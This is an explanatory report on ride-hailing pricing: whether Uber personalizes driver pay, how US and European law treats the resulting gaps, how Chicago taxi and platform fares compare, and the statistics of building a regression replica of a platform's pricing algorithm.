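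Changing the rating scale may reduce bias in passengers' ratings. Liu and colleagues wrote that there was no effective technical way to remove hidden bias from these ratings and suggested limiting their influence on pay. Lambin and Palikot cite later work by Botelho and colleagues (2025), who found that replacing a five-star scale with a two-point one eliminated a racial gap in ratings on a home-repair platform. The change would still need testing on rides.

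Late cancellations, which drivers of color reported more often to Petrucci and colleagues, affect pay more directly. If two extra cancellations a day took 15 minutes each, a driver who normally takes in $220 in 10 hours would lose about $11, minus any cancellation fees, though pay per trip hour would not change.

### Does Uber set pay for each driver?

To test whether Uber pays individual drivers differently for the same work, an auditor needs trip records linked to drivers, which Chicago does not publish. Kala, an economist, obtained such records from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, an academic group that collects them from volunteers. The data cover 1.91 million trips by 647 Uber drivers in 46 states between January 2021 and June 2025, but three-quarters of the trips began in five states.

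The study, a preliminary draft dated April 2026, first regresses the driver's base pay (before surge, bonuses and tips) on the trip's distance, duration, place, time and type. The regression also estimates a fixed effect for each driver. A driver with a fixed effect of 50 cents earns 50 cents more per trip than a reference driver on comparable trips. The fixed effect reflects everything about the driver that stays the same, from local knowledge to any personalized pay. These lasting differences accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in pay.

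Kala then used Uber's switch from rate cards to upfront pay. By drivers' accounts, upfront pay reached 6 of the states in March 2022 and another 25 that September, while 15 kept the rate card. This variation between states allows a method called difference-in-differences. If average pay falls from $16.00 to $15.50 in states that switch and rises from $16.00 to $16.50 in the others, the estimated effect of the switch is −$1.00. The method assumes that, without the switch, average pay would have changed by the same amount in both sets of states.

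The driver fixed effects spread out after 2022 in the states that switched and stayed much the same elsewhere, as they would if pay were personalized.

The average effect on pay is less certain. The simplest estimate is a loss of 76 cents a trip, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about $2.00 to a gain of about 50 cents. The draft also gives other estimates. One equation gives a loss of $1.27 for a driver who never rejects an offer and about $1.00 for a driver with the average rejection rate of 26 percent. A second method gives a loss of 69 cents. The conclusion gives a loss of $2.41, which is in none of the tables.

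The study's most important result is that drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more from the switch. The extra loss was about 11 cents a trip for every 10-percentage-point difference in rejection rate, or $14 over a month of 130 trips. Kala treats the rejection rate as a sign of the lowest pay a driver would accept (the reservation wage) and argues that Uber's algorithm infers this from past decisions. The evidence is borderline because the standard error implies a p-value of about 0.07, although one table marks the result as significant at the 1 percent level.

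A mathematical model in the draft explains why a platform might want to learn drivers' reservation wages. Suppose a passenger pays $26, and some drivers would accept $10 while others want $16. The platform can offer everyone $16, or make a lower first offer and treat acceptance as a sign that the driver is cheap. The lower offer pays off if the share of cheap drivers exceeds

(26 − 16) / (26 − 10) = 62.5 percent

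Drivers who foresee this have a reason to reject some acceptable offers early on. If they consider only the current offer, the threshold falls to about 45 percent, and sorting them benefits the platform in more cases.

The link with rejection rates has another possible explanation, because the switch also changed what drivers could see. Under the rate card, a driver considering an offer saw roughly how far away the pickup was, but not the pay or the destination. Under upfront pay, the driver sees both. Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same four trips of equal length, for $10, $12, $14 and $16. One accepts them all and averages $13 a trip, while the other rejects the $10 trip and averages $14. Selective drivers would therefore earn more per trip after the switch, and the spread of fixed effects would widen, even if Uber made identical offers to everyone.

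Kala's results for passengers fit this explanation well. After the switch, passengers carried by more selective drivers paid higher fares, which Kala interprets as Uber charging more to cover those drivers' higher pay. But Uber says it sets the passenger's price before the passenger requests the ride, and so before any driver has accepted it. It seems more likely that selective drivers chose trips with higher fares. Records of the offers that drivers rejected could show which explanation is right, but the dataset doesn't include them.

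The rejection rate is a weak measure because it covers only a driver's latest three months, long after most of the trips took place. Lower pay may also have led drivers to reject more offers. Kala tried to estimate what each driver's rate would have been without the switch. Using these estimates made the link about six times as large, but it was still too imprecise to be significant at the 5 percent level.

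The dates are also approximate. According to Uber's page, the first American cities got upfront pay in 2021, so the study probably counts some upfront trips as rate-card trips. The two sets of trips also differed greatly. In one comparison, base pay averaged $11.51 for trips after the switch and $17.39 for the rest.

Hourly pay can fall by a smaller percentage than pay per trip. Kala found that the switch cut the time between trips by about 1.6 minutes. With the sample's averages of $16.22 a trip, 16.2 minutes of driving and 17.4 minutes between trips, a driver earns about $28.90 an hour. If each trip pays $1.00 less and the time between trips is 1.6 minutes shorter, the driver earns about $28.50 an hour. Pay per trip falls by 6 percent, but hourly pay falls by less than 2 percent.

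This analysis does not cover race, which the dataset does not record. If Uber personalized pay as Kala suggests, a group whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower than another's would lose about $14 more a month. That is too small to account for a gap of several dollars an hour.

### Uber's denial

Uber denies setting pay this way. It responded to a draft of Dubal's article by saying it did not tailor fares to the least a driver might accept. According to Computer Weekly, it said it did not consider race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history when calculating fares. That contradicts Kala's explanation, because a driver's acceptance rate is the reverse of the rejection rate. Uber stood by its denial in 2024.

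Uber's denial does not rule out personalized matching. Khosrowshahi, the company's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that Uber could do better at "targeting different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences or behavior. This might suit a driver who likes airport runs, but it might also give some drivers more profitable work than others. Dubal's definition includes decisions about who gets which trip, so Uber could be right about its pay formula and still be doing some of what Dubal describes.

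Uber's published pricing principles rule out using personal data to personalize consumer prices, except for discounts, and using race, ethnicity, gender or disability to set prices or promotions. They do not mention drivers' pay. Leaving race out of a pay formula would not prevent unequal effects, because where a driver works or how passengers rate the driver could be closely correlated with race.

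Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that secrecy was the real problem, because it made verification impossible.

### How US law treats the gaps

The main American laws against pay discrimination protect employees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and the Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal work. Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors. As Dubal explains, drivers who sued under either law would first have to show that they were employees.

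Title VII distinguishes two kinds of discrimination case, which match two of the claims above. Disparate treatment is intentional unequal treatment. Disparate impact is a neutral policy with unequal effects, which can be illegal even without intent to discriminate, as the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. An employer can defend such a policy by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Uber's 7 percent gender gap could only have led to a disparate impact case, and Dubal found in 2023 that neither the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission nor any private plaintiff had brought one.

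Contractors have some protection against racial discrimination under Section 1981, a federal law from 1866 that covers all kinds of contracts. But they have to prove intent, so a pay gap like the one in the Chicago survey would not be enough. Section 1981 does not cover sex. Health insurance and time on the job are not protected characteristics under any of these laws, even for employees.

Personalized pay is legal as long as it doesn't violate minimum-wage or antidiscrimination laws, according to Dubal's view as reported by Fordham Law News. The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks courts might come to treat it as an unfair trade practice, but knew of no case that had tested this. Making drivers employees would not end personalized pay, according to Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions*. Drivers would gain a wage floor and overtime pay, but platforms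 could still vary pay from person to person above the minimum.

European drivers have used data protection law, which does not require them to prove a pay gap between groups. Computer Weekly reported that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had to explain which factors it used in its fare decisions and how it weighted them, though it could withhold trade secrets. In September 2026, the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reported the claim that Uber's pay system broke privacy laws and pushed down earnings. The group estimates that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

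## Comparing taxi and ride-hailing fares like for like

Whether platforms overcharge passengers depends on two prices for the same trip. Liu and colleagues write f(X) for the platform's fare on trip X and g(X) for the taxi's, so the fare difference is

D(X) = f(X) − g(X)

X stands for everything about the trip that affects its price, including the route, distance and departure time. If a platform would charge $26 and a taxi $20, D is $6. A negative D means the platform is cheaper.

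D is defined for a single trip. Judging whether platform fares are higher in general requires averaging D over many trips, and the choice of trips can change the answer.

### Whose trips, and at what moments

Suppose a city has only two kinds of trip, and taxis and platforms each carry 100 passengers.

| | Taxi fare | Platform fare | Difference | Taxi trips | Platform trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
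| Short, downtown | $9 | $11 | +$2 | 80 | 30 |
| Long, to outer areas | $30 | $24 | −$6 | 20 | 70 |

Averaged over the taxi trips, the difference is 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $6 = $0.40, so taxi passengers would have paid slightly more on the platform. Averaged over the platform trips, it is 0.3 × $2 − 0.7 × $6 = −$3.60, so platform passengers saved money. Platform passengers actually paid $6.90 more on average than taxi passengers ($20.10 versus $13.20), but only because they took longer trips.

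Liu and colleagues average over taxi trips and assume that these are a representative sample of rides, which is doubtful. Some people hail a cab because the app is showing a surge price, which would make taxi trips unusually common when platforms are expensive. Others take cabs from hotels and stations for short rides downtown. The result is therefore best read as an estimate for people who took taxis.

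Surge periods raise a similar problem. Suppose a trip always costs $20 by taxi, while a platform charges $16 in an ordinary hour and $32 during a surge. In each hour 100 people want to make the trip. All 100 accept the ordinary price, but only 40 accept the surge price. Weighted by trips taken, the platform costs (100 × −$4 + 40 × $12) / 140, or 57 cents, more than the taxi on average. The gap rises to $4 when weighted by trips wanted. Chicago's public file contains only trips taken, so a comparison based on it gives little weight to surges in which most people turned down the price.

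### What the taxi meter charges

Chicago's meter rates did not change between January 2016 and 2026. The City of Chicago's *New Taxi Fare Rate Sheet and Taximeter Fare* (2015) sets a charge of $3.25 for the first ninth of a mile, 25 cents for each further ninth and 20 cents for each 36 seconds. As a formula:

fare = $3.25 + $0.25 × (9 × miles − 1) + $0.20 × (seconds / 36)

A trip of 5 miles and 18 minutes costs $3.25 + $11.00 + $6.00 = $20.25. The passenger placard that the City of Chicago (2020) issued for cabs simplifies the distance charge to $2.25 a mile, which gives $20.50. (Crowe's study for the city prints the time charge as 25 cents, which would add $1.50, but the placard it cites has 20 cents.)

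The rate sheet doesn't make clear whether the meter charges for time while the cab is moving at normal speed. New York's meter charges for time only in slow traffic or at a stop. If Chicago's works the same way, the example trip could cost as little as $14.25.

In April 2026, the city council approved a fare increase of about 20 percent, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Council fails to override Johnson veto of minimum wage increase freeze* (2026). Under the mayor's proposal, as described in CBS News' *Mayor Brandon Johnson's proposed fare hike for Chicago taxi industry stalls*, the first ninth of a mile would still cost $3.25, but the charge for each further ninth of a mile and for each 45 seconds would be 31 cents. Audacy's report on the committee vote gave the same mileage rate, $2.79 a mile. The distance and time charges would both rise by 24 percent, but the example trip would rise by only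 20 percent, from $20.25 to $24.33, because the starting charge stays the same. The proposal also added $2.50 at rush hour, which would bring the trip to $26.83.

Taxi passengers may currently also pay a small fuel surcharge. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago taxi fuel surcharge in effect* reported that drivers could add one because gasoline had stayed above $5 a gallon. The surcharges the city allowed in 2009 and 2010 were 50 cents or $1 a trip, according to the City of Chicago (2022).

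The formula does not cover every taxi ride. On trips to the suburbs, passengers generally pay one and a half times the meter rate beyond the city limits. Taxis also charge a small amount for extra passengers. More importantly, taxis that passengers book by app can set prices much as Uber does. City law lets these taxis charge fares that differ from the meter and vary with demand if the passenger first accepts a quote, and the final fare can be up to 20 percent above that quote. The taxi app Curb announced in July 2021 that it would show passengers the full price in advance. The City of Chicago's *Public Vehicle Industry Notice* (2025) reminds drivers that passengers may pay a quoted fare only if they book through Curb or another app, Arro, and must otherwise pay the metered fare.

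Liu and colleagues chose taxis as their benchmark because taxi pricing is more transparent and fixed. That is true of cabs hailed on the street, but by 2023 the city's taxi file could also include upfront fares. An auditor could look for these by calculating the metered fare for each trip from its recorded miles and minutes. For trips within the city, recorded fares far from the metered fare would probably be upfront fares or errors.

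### Taxes, fees and tips

Chicago taxes ride-hailing by the trip and taxis by the vehicle. Uber's *New surcharges mandated by the City of Chicago* (2019), which the company has since updated, lists $1.25 in charges on an ordinary solo ride, made up of a $1.13 transportation tax, 10 cents for accessible vehicles and 2 cents for administration. Trips that start or end in a congestion zone between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. cost another $1.50. Trips to or from the airports, Navy Pier or the McCormick Place convention center cost another $5.

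The congestion charge applied only downtown until January 2026 and now affects many more passengers. According to Axios' *New Uber fees and other Chicago hikes in 2026* (2026), one zone runs along the lake from Foster Avenue to 31st Street and extends as far west as Western Avenue in places. A second covers part of the South Side around the University of Chicago.

The tax on a taxi changed from $3.50 for each day of use to $98 a month in July 2026, according to EY's *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes* (2026). For a cab that makes 280 trips a month, the monthly tax comes to 35 cents a trip. It doesn't appear as a separate charge on each ride, so the metered fare has to cover it.

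These differences can change which ride costs less. Suppose a platform charges $22 for the 5-mile trip in a congestion zone, and the taxi charges the new meter rate. The table assumes that the 50-cent electronic payment fee on the 2020 placard still applies, and that the passenger would tip a taxi driver 15 percent and a platform driver $1.

| What the comparison counts | Taxi | Platform | Platform minus taxi |
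|---|---|---|---|
| Trip fare only | $24.33 | $22.00 | −$2.33 |
| Plus city charges of $2.75 | $24.33 | $24.75 | +$0.42 |
| Plus the electronic payment fee | $24.83 | $24.75 | −$0.08 |
| Plus tips | $28.48 | $25.75 | −$2.73 |

Tips are hard to compare in practice, because taxi records include them only when the passenger pays by card, as Schneider points out.

Liu and colleagues compare trip fares alone, arguing that taxes, tolls and service fees are not part of the pricing algorithm. Excluding taxes makes sense because the platform doesn't control them, but excluding the platform's own fees makes less sense. A company that cut its trip fare by $1 and raised its service fee by $1 would look cheaper in this comparison, although passengers would pay the same.

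### What Chicago's raw averages hide

Crowe's study for the City of Chicago calculated the average fare in each of its 12 weeks from 2018 to 2020. These are some of them, with the average for all 12 weeks at the bottom:

| Week beginning | Ride-hailing | Taxi | Taxi minus ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2018 | $11.13 | $14.76 | $3.63 |
| October 1, 2019 | $12.29 | $15.07 | $2.78 |
| December 31, 2019 | $12.99 | $13.64 | $0.65 |
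| April 1, 2020 | $11.09 | $15.25 | $4.16 |
| July 1, 2020 | $15.57 | $16.55 | $0.98 |
| October 1, 2020 | $12.94 | $16.52 | $3.58 |
| All 12 weeks | $11.18 | $13.82 | $2.64 |

Ride-hailing was cheaper than taxis on average in every week, but the gap varied widely. It nearly closed in one week of July 2020, when taxis made 27,600 trips, compared with 225,094 in the same week of 2018. The gap was even narrower around New Year 2020.

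Even the $2.64 gap depends on how the weeks are weighted. Both 12-week averages count busy weeks more heavily, but taxis and platforms were busy in different weeks. By late 2020, taxis had lost a larger share of their trips than the platforms had, and platform fares had risen. Weighting the platforms' weekly averages by taxi trips instead lowers the ride-hailing average to $10.81 and widens the gap to $3.01.

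The average taxi fare rose from $12.30 in the first week of 2018 to $16.52 in October 2020, while the meter rates stayed the same. Taxi passengers must therefore have been taking longer or slower trips, unless fares quoted on the apps account for the rise. That change in trips alone would have raised the average fare by more than $4, which is larger than the gap between the two services.

Additional charges could also cancel out the gap. The city's study reprints figures from Manzo and Bruno's sample of ride-hailing trips in September 2019, when the average fare was $12.99, the average tip 81 cents and the average total $17.02. That leaves $3.22 for taxes, fees and tolls, which is more than the $2.64. Adding $3.22 to the average ride-hailing fare for the first week of October 2019 gives $15.51, 44 cents more than the average taxi fare that week. However, the samples differ, and some taxi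 passengers also paid tolls or fees on top of the fare.

*Chicago congestion tax on rideshare trips takes effect* (Schulte, 2020) reports that the city's basic tax was 72 cents a trip until January 2020. The other $2.50 of the $3.22 must have come from airport and venue charges, tolls and the platforms' own fees. Leaving out additional charges therefore omits some fees that the platforms set themselves.

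None of these comparisons accounts for distance. The average trip in the 2019 sample was 6.75 miles. At the meter rates, a fare of $13.82 would pay for about 3 miles in 12 minutes, or a little under 5 miles with no charge for time. Platform passengers therefore probably traveled much farther for their money.

The meter formula allows a fairer comparison. Because it is linear, applying it to the sample's average trip distance and duration gives approximately the sample's average metered fare.

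| Average ride-hailing trip | September 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6.75 miles | 6.39 miles |
| Duration | 19.4 minutes | 15.9 minutes |
| Platform's trip fare | $12.99 | $13.36 |
| Additional charges | $3.22 | $3.93 |
| Passenger's cost before tip | $16.21 | $17.29 |
| Taxi meter, counting all the time | $24.67 | $22.67 |
| Taxi meter, distance only | $18.19 | $17.38 |

In 2019, a taxi would have cost these passengers $1.98 to $8.46 more than they paid, even with the platform's additional charges included. The raw gap of $2.64 probably understated how much they saved on the fare itself. The calculation leaves out tips, taxi tolls and the higher rate for suburban trips.

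By September 2020, the advantage had shrunk to between 9 cents and $5.38. The average platform fare rose by only 2.8 percent, but trips were 18 percent quicker and also shorter, so the fare per mile rose by nearly 9 percent. Part of the increase may be because Uber and Lyft suspended shared rides, which are cheaper, in March 2020. Taxes also rose. According to the City of Chicago, the fees on a solo trip from January 2020 were $1.25, or $3.00 with the downtown surcharge.

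These figures describe trips that people took on platforms. Taxi passengers took shorter trips, so platforms could still have been more expensive for them, as in the invented city.

### Platform fares in different neighborhoods

A citywide average can also hide differences between neighborhoods. Pandey and Caliskan (2021), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, examined 100 million Chicago ride-hailing trips. They linked each trip's pickup and drop-off census tracts to survey statistics on residents' race, age, income and education, then compared fares between contrasting neighborhoods.

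They measured each gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If fares had a standard deviation of $10, a d of 0.32 would mean a gap of $3.20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

To get a figure for the whole city, Pandey and Caliskan combined their estimates with a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis that allows the true effect to vary from one estimate to another. It gives each estimate a weight of

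1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the estimate's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. With 100 million trips, v is likely to be tiny for most estimates, so they count almost equally however many trips each is based on.

| Neighborhoods with higher fares | Combined effect size |
|---|---|
| More non-white residents | −0.32 |
| More residents below the poverty line | −0.28 |
| Younger residents | 0.69 |
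| More highly educated residents | 0.24 |

The researchers associate all four characteristics with higher fares, so the minus signs presumably reflect which group they subtracted from which. The gaps for race and poverty are fairly small. If fares followed a bell curve, a random trip from the group with higher fares would cost more than a random trip from the other group 59 percent of the time when d is 0.32, and 69 percent when d is 0.69.

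Pandey and Caliskan conclude that demand cannot explain the higher fares in non-white and poor neighborhoods, which leaves supply as a possible explanation. If few drivers work in an area, even modest demand can cause a surge. They raise this possibility in their poster, asking whether bonuses elsewhere in the city draw drivers away from these neighborhoods. If so, the pricing rule would be neutral but have unequal effects, and the "price discrimination" in the title would not mean that the algorithm used race.

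The results also describe neighborhoods rather than individual passengers, so a wealthy visitor leaving a poor neighborhood counts toward that neighborhood's fares. The pattern is hard to interpret because poverty and high education are both associated with higher fares. Areas near universities could have both, but the two associations might also come from different parts of the city and have different causes.

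Missing locations may also have affected the results. The method needs census tracts, which the city often withholds in poorer areas, so fares on the remaining trips may not be typical.

Pandey and Caliskan did not compare ride-hailing fares with taxi fares, so their study doesn't show whether ride-hailing is cheaper anywhere in Chicago. It does suggest that the difference between the two fares, D, varies across the city. Taxi meter rates are the same throughout Chicago, so if platforms charge more for the same trip in some neighborhoods, riders there save less by switching from a taxi.

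### Comparisons in New York and London

An early New York study, *OpenStreetCab* (Salnikov, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2015), came closer to comparing the same trips. The researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of yellow taxi trips from 2013 and sent each pair to Uber's public price service, which returned a minimum and maximum estimate for Uber X, then the company's cheapest option. They compared the midpoint of the two estimates with what the taxi passenger had paid, including the tip.

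Yellow taxis were $1.40 cheaper than Uber X at the median. Uber X tended to be more expensive for rides that cost less than $35 by taxi and cheaper for rides that cost more. Most taxi trips were short, so taxis were cheaper for most of these passengers. Leaving out tips would have made taxis look cheaper still.

The $35 crossover may be partly an artifact of sorting the trips by taxi price. Suppose taxis charge between $30 and $40 for the same route, depending on traffic and tips, and Uber always estimates $35. Uber will look $5 more expensive next to the $30 taxi rides and $5 cheaper next to the $40 ones, although the two services cost the same on average. Sorting by distance would avoid this problem.

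Salnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the time of day or day of the week. The study might compare a taxi ride from a Friday night in 2013 with an Uber estimate from a quiet morning in 2014, so it can't show how surge pricing affected the comparison. The difference in years mattered less, because taxi rates had last changed in 2012.

The researchers also built an app to tell passengers which service was cheaper. *Mining Open Datasets for Transparency in Taxi Transport in Metropolitan Environments* (2015) describes how it worked. The app divided New York into a grid, averaged the price of all past taxi trips between the passenger's starting cell and destination cell, and compared that average with Uber's current estimate. It could therefore compare Uber's rush-hour price with a taxi average that included midnight trips.

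New York's prices have since changed too much for the $1.40 gap to be a guide. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that a 2022 increase in meter rates raised the average cost of a yellow taxi ride by 23 percent. That would add $2.76 to a $12 ride, nearly twice the old gap, though Uber's fares have also changed.

In a later study, *Developing and Deploying a Taxi Price Comparison Mobile App in the Wild* (2017), Noulas, Salnikov and colleagues tested Uber against London's black cabs on the street and found a tradeoff between price and journey time. Experienced cab drivers usually reached the destination faster than drivers who relied on navigation systems. For a passenger who values time at $20 an hour, a ride that arrives six minutes sooner is the better deal if it costs less than $2 extra.

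Differences in speed also complicate the estimate of D. Liu and colleagues use the miles and minutes a taxi recorded to estimate what a platform would have charged for the same trip. If a platform driver would have needed 21 minutes for a trip that took the taxi 18, an estimate based on the taxi's time will probably be too low.

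## Building a replica of a secret pricing algorithm

To find the fare difference D(X) for the 5.8 million taxi trips in their data, Liu and colleagues needed both the platform's fare, f(X), and the recorded taxi fare, g(X). They trained a replica model, f̂(X) (read as "f-hat"), to predict what a platform would have charged, because the apps don't quote prices for trips taken in 2023.

### The procedure

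1. Take the recorded ride-hailing trips and set some of them aside for testing.
2. On the remaining trips, fit a linear regression that predicts the trip fare from the distance in miles, the duration in seconds, the start time, and the pickup and drop-off locations.
3. Predict the fares of the trips set aside and compare the predictions with the recorded fares.
4. Enter the same details for each taxi trip, which gives f̂(X), the estimated platform fare.
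5. Subtract the taxi fare to get an estimate of D(X).

Suppose the regression produces a formula of $4.00 plus $1.20 a mile and 35 cents a minute, with $1.50 added for a particular time and place. For the previous section's taxi trip of 5 miles and 18 minutes, the estimated platform fare is $4.00 + $6.00 + $6.30 + $1.50 = $17.80. The taxi meter charged $20.25, so the estimated difference is −$2.45.

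The third step guards against a model that fits the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data. That risk is small with 81 million trips and a simple formula. A more important limitation is that the test uses ride-hailing trips, while the study applies the model to taxi trips.

### How close the predictions came

On the trips set aside, the best linear regression had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of $5.35 and an R² of 0.70. The RMSE is a typical size of error in dollars. To calculate it, a researcher squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

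RMSE = √(average of (actual fare − predicted fare)²)

RMSE gives large errors extra weight because it squares them. Errors of $1, $1 and $10 average $4, but their RMSE is $5.83. If the replica's errors follow a bell curve, half of its predictions are within about $3.60 of the actual fare.

R² compares the model with a much cruder method, which is to predict the average fare for every trip:

R² = 1 − (model's average squared error) / (average squared error when predicting the average)

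R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average. The reported R² of 0.70 and RMSE of $5.35 imply that predicting the average would have given an RMSE of 5.35 / √0.30, or $9.77. The replica therefore reduced the squared error by 70 percent, but the RMSE by only 45 percent.

The $5.35 error is 22 percent of $24.71, the average passenger charge in the Uber records that Calacci and colleagues collected elsewhere in the country, and 41 percent of $12.94, the average ride-hailing fare in Chicago in the first week of October 2020. It is also about twice the $2.64 gap between average taxi and ride-hailing fares in the city's 2018–2020 figures.

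R² is harder to compare between studies because it depends on how much the predicted values vary. *One Size Fits None* (Eglinskas, 2026) used linear regression to predict tips in New York taxis. The predictions were off by an average of $1.38 for green taxis and $1.47 for yellow taxis, yet R² was lower for green taxis (0.48 versus 0.61). Tips in green taxis varied less, so the model had less room to improve on guessing the average tip.

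More inputs can make predictions much more accurate. Binns and colleagues used more than 60 variables to predict British Uber drivers' pay and reached an R² of 0.86 within 2023 and 0.89 within 2024, although most of their models failed when applied across Uber's change of pricing system. Predicting pay is different from predicting fares, but an R² of 0.70 is probably well below what a researcher with more complete records could achieve.

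### Predicting one trip and predicting an average

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the fare for a single trip. If the replica's errors follow a bell curve and have the same spread for all trips, a 95 percent prediction interval extends 1.96 × $5.35, or $10.49, either side of the estimate. For the trip with an estimated platform fare of $17.80, the interval runs from $7.31 to $28.29. The taxi fare of $20.25 is well inside this range, so the replica can't show which service was cheaper for this passenger.

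A confidence interval for an average is far narrower, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of trips:

| What the researcher estimates | 95 percent interval, either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Fare for one trip | $10.49 |
| Average fare for 100 trips | $1.05 |
| Average fare for 10,000 trips | 10 cents |
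| Average fare for 5.8 million trips | less than half a cent |

More training data would not narrow the first interval much. With 81 million trips, the regression already estimates the average fare for trips of a given length, time and place to within a few cents at most, if its formula is right. Adding trips would not reduce how much individual fares vary around that average.

Liu and colleagues call the intervals they calculated for individual trips "confidence intervals", but these intervals must have been closer to prediction intervals, because only about 16 percent of taxi fares fell outside them. Confidence intervals for an average fare would have been so narrow that nearly every taxi fare would have fallen outside.

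Using one interval width for all trips can also mislead. Suppose half of all trips are short, with a typical error of $3, and half are long, with a typical error of $7. The overall RMSE is $5.39, almost the same as in the study. An interval of $10.49 on either side of the predicted fare would contain the actual fare for practically every short trip but only about 87 percent of long trips. A researcher should calculate separate intervals for short and long trips.

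### Scatter cancels out, but a shared bias does not

The tiny intervals for averages assume that the replica is right on average. Here are four invented trips and two replicas:

| Trip | Platform's actual fare | Replica A | Error | Replica B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $17 | +$5 | $10 | −$2 |
| 2 | $18 | $12 | −$6 | $16 | −$2 |
| 3 | $25 | $29 | +$4 | $23 | −$2 |
| 4 | $33 | $30 | −$3 | $31 | −$2 |
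| Average | $22 | $22 | $0 | $20 | −$2 |

Replica B has a lower RMSE than replica A ($2.00 compared with $4.64), but it underestimates every fare. If the taxi fares for these trips averaged $21, the platform was $1 more expensive on average. Replica A gives this result correctly, while replica B makes the platform look $1 cheaper than taxis.

Errors like replica A's rarely cancel exactly over four trips, but over 10,000 trips they would typically shift the average by about 5 cents. Replica B's average would still be $2 too low after 10 million trips.

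Accuracy on individual cases therefore doesn't guarantee a correct average for a group. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) show this with Florida voter records in *Do We Really Even Need Data?* They guessed each voter's race from their surname, then estimated turnout by race. The guesses were 96 percent accurate for the "other" group, but its estimated turnout was off by 1.7 percentage points. For white voters, the guesses were only 80 percent accurate, yet the turnout estimate was off by 1 point.

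Some errors fall between scatter and bias because groups of trips share them. If a concert lets out and surge pricing raises every fare nearby, a replica that lacks surge data will be too low for all those trips at once. For trips in equal groups, the effective number of independent trips is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of trips, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With 10,000 trips in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only 917. The interval for the average then extends 35 cents either side instead of 10.

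### Four sources of error

**Random scatter.** Two trips with identical details can have different fares, though chance may explain little of the difference. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) notes that pricing algorithms usually return the same price for the same inputs. Most of the apparent scatter would then come from inputs the researcher doesn't have, or from a formula that is too simple. Some of it could be truly random, since Uber says it may test pricing in ways it does not describe, and a test could assign prices at random. The city's rounding of fares accounts for about 2 percent of the replica's squared error.

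The ordinary formula for a regression's standard errors assumes that the errors have the same spread for every observation. Huang and Hooker compared it with a corrected formula that uses each observation's own error, using car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies. In that audit, some corrected standard errors were larger than the ordinary ones and others were smaller, by up to a factor of 2.6.

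The replica has no information on surge, the company, the type of car or any offer made to a particular passenger. These probably vary differently for taxi trips than for ride-hailing trips, so their effects may not average out. Suppose five out of six ride-hailing passengers on a route pay $18 for an ordinary car and the sixth pays $30 for a large one. The replica predicts the average, $20, which is $2 too high for a taxi passenger who would have chosen the ordinary car. Surge can make the prediction too low, because it is based on the average for that hour and people may hail taxis when the app is showing a higher price. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger in Chicago.

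**The wrong formula.** A linear regression adds up separate amounts for each input unless the researcher tells it to combine them. Surge in its older form multiplies the fare. Suppose a short trip costs $10 and a long one $40, a surge raises both by half, and all four combinations are equally common. The best formula that adds one amount for a long trip and another for a surge is wrong every time:

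| | Actual fare | Best additive formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no surge | $10.00 | $6.25 | −$3.75 |
| Short, surge | $15.00 | $18.75 | +$3.75 |
| Long, no surge | $40.00 | $43.75 | +$3.75 |
| Long, surge | $60.00 | $56.25 | −$3.75 |

The start time can cause a similar problem. If the researcher enters the hour as a number from 0 to 23, the regression can only make fares rise or fall steadily through the day, so it can't fit peaks at both 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. A separate indicator for each hour avoids this. Liu and colleagues do not say how they entered times and locations.

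**Taxi trips that differ from the training trips.** Linear regression normally makes the errors average zero on its training trips, but not necessarily on other trips. Suppose the replica is $2.10 too low for short trips and 90 cents too high for long ones. In the invented city of the previous section, 30 percent of platform trips were short, so the errors cancel (0.3 × −$2.10 + 0.7 × $0.90 = $0). But 80 percent of taxi trips were short, so the replica is too low by $1.50 on average for taxi trips (0.8 × −$2.10 + 0.2 × $0.90), which the test on ride-hailing trips would not reveal.

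For this reason, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures a replica's agreement with the original over a stated set of inputs, which need not be the set used for training. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The R² between the two was about 0.65 in the middle range and in the highest-income tenth, but 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. A replica's agreement with the original can therefore fall sharply or barely change when the population changes, so a researcher has to test the replica on the new population.

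### What a replica reveals about the algorithm

A replica estimates what the platform typically charges for a given kind of trip, which smooths out the extremes. With an R² of 0.70, its predictions for ride-hailing trips would have a standard deviation of about $8.17, compared with $9.77 for the actual fares. The missing variation includes surges and discounts, which are often what passengers complain about.

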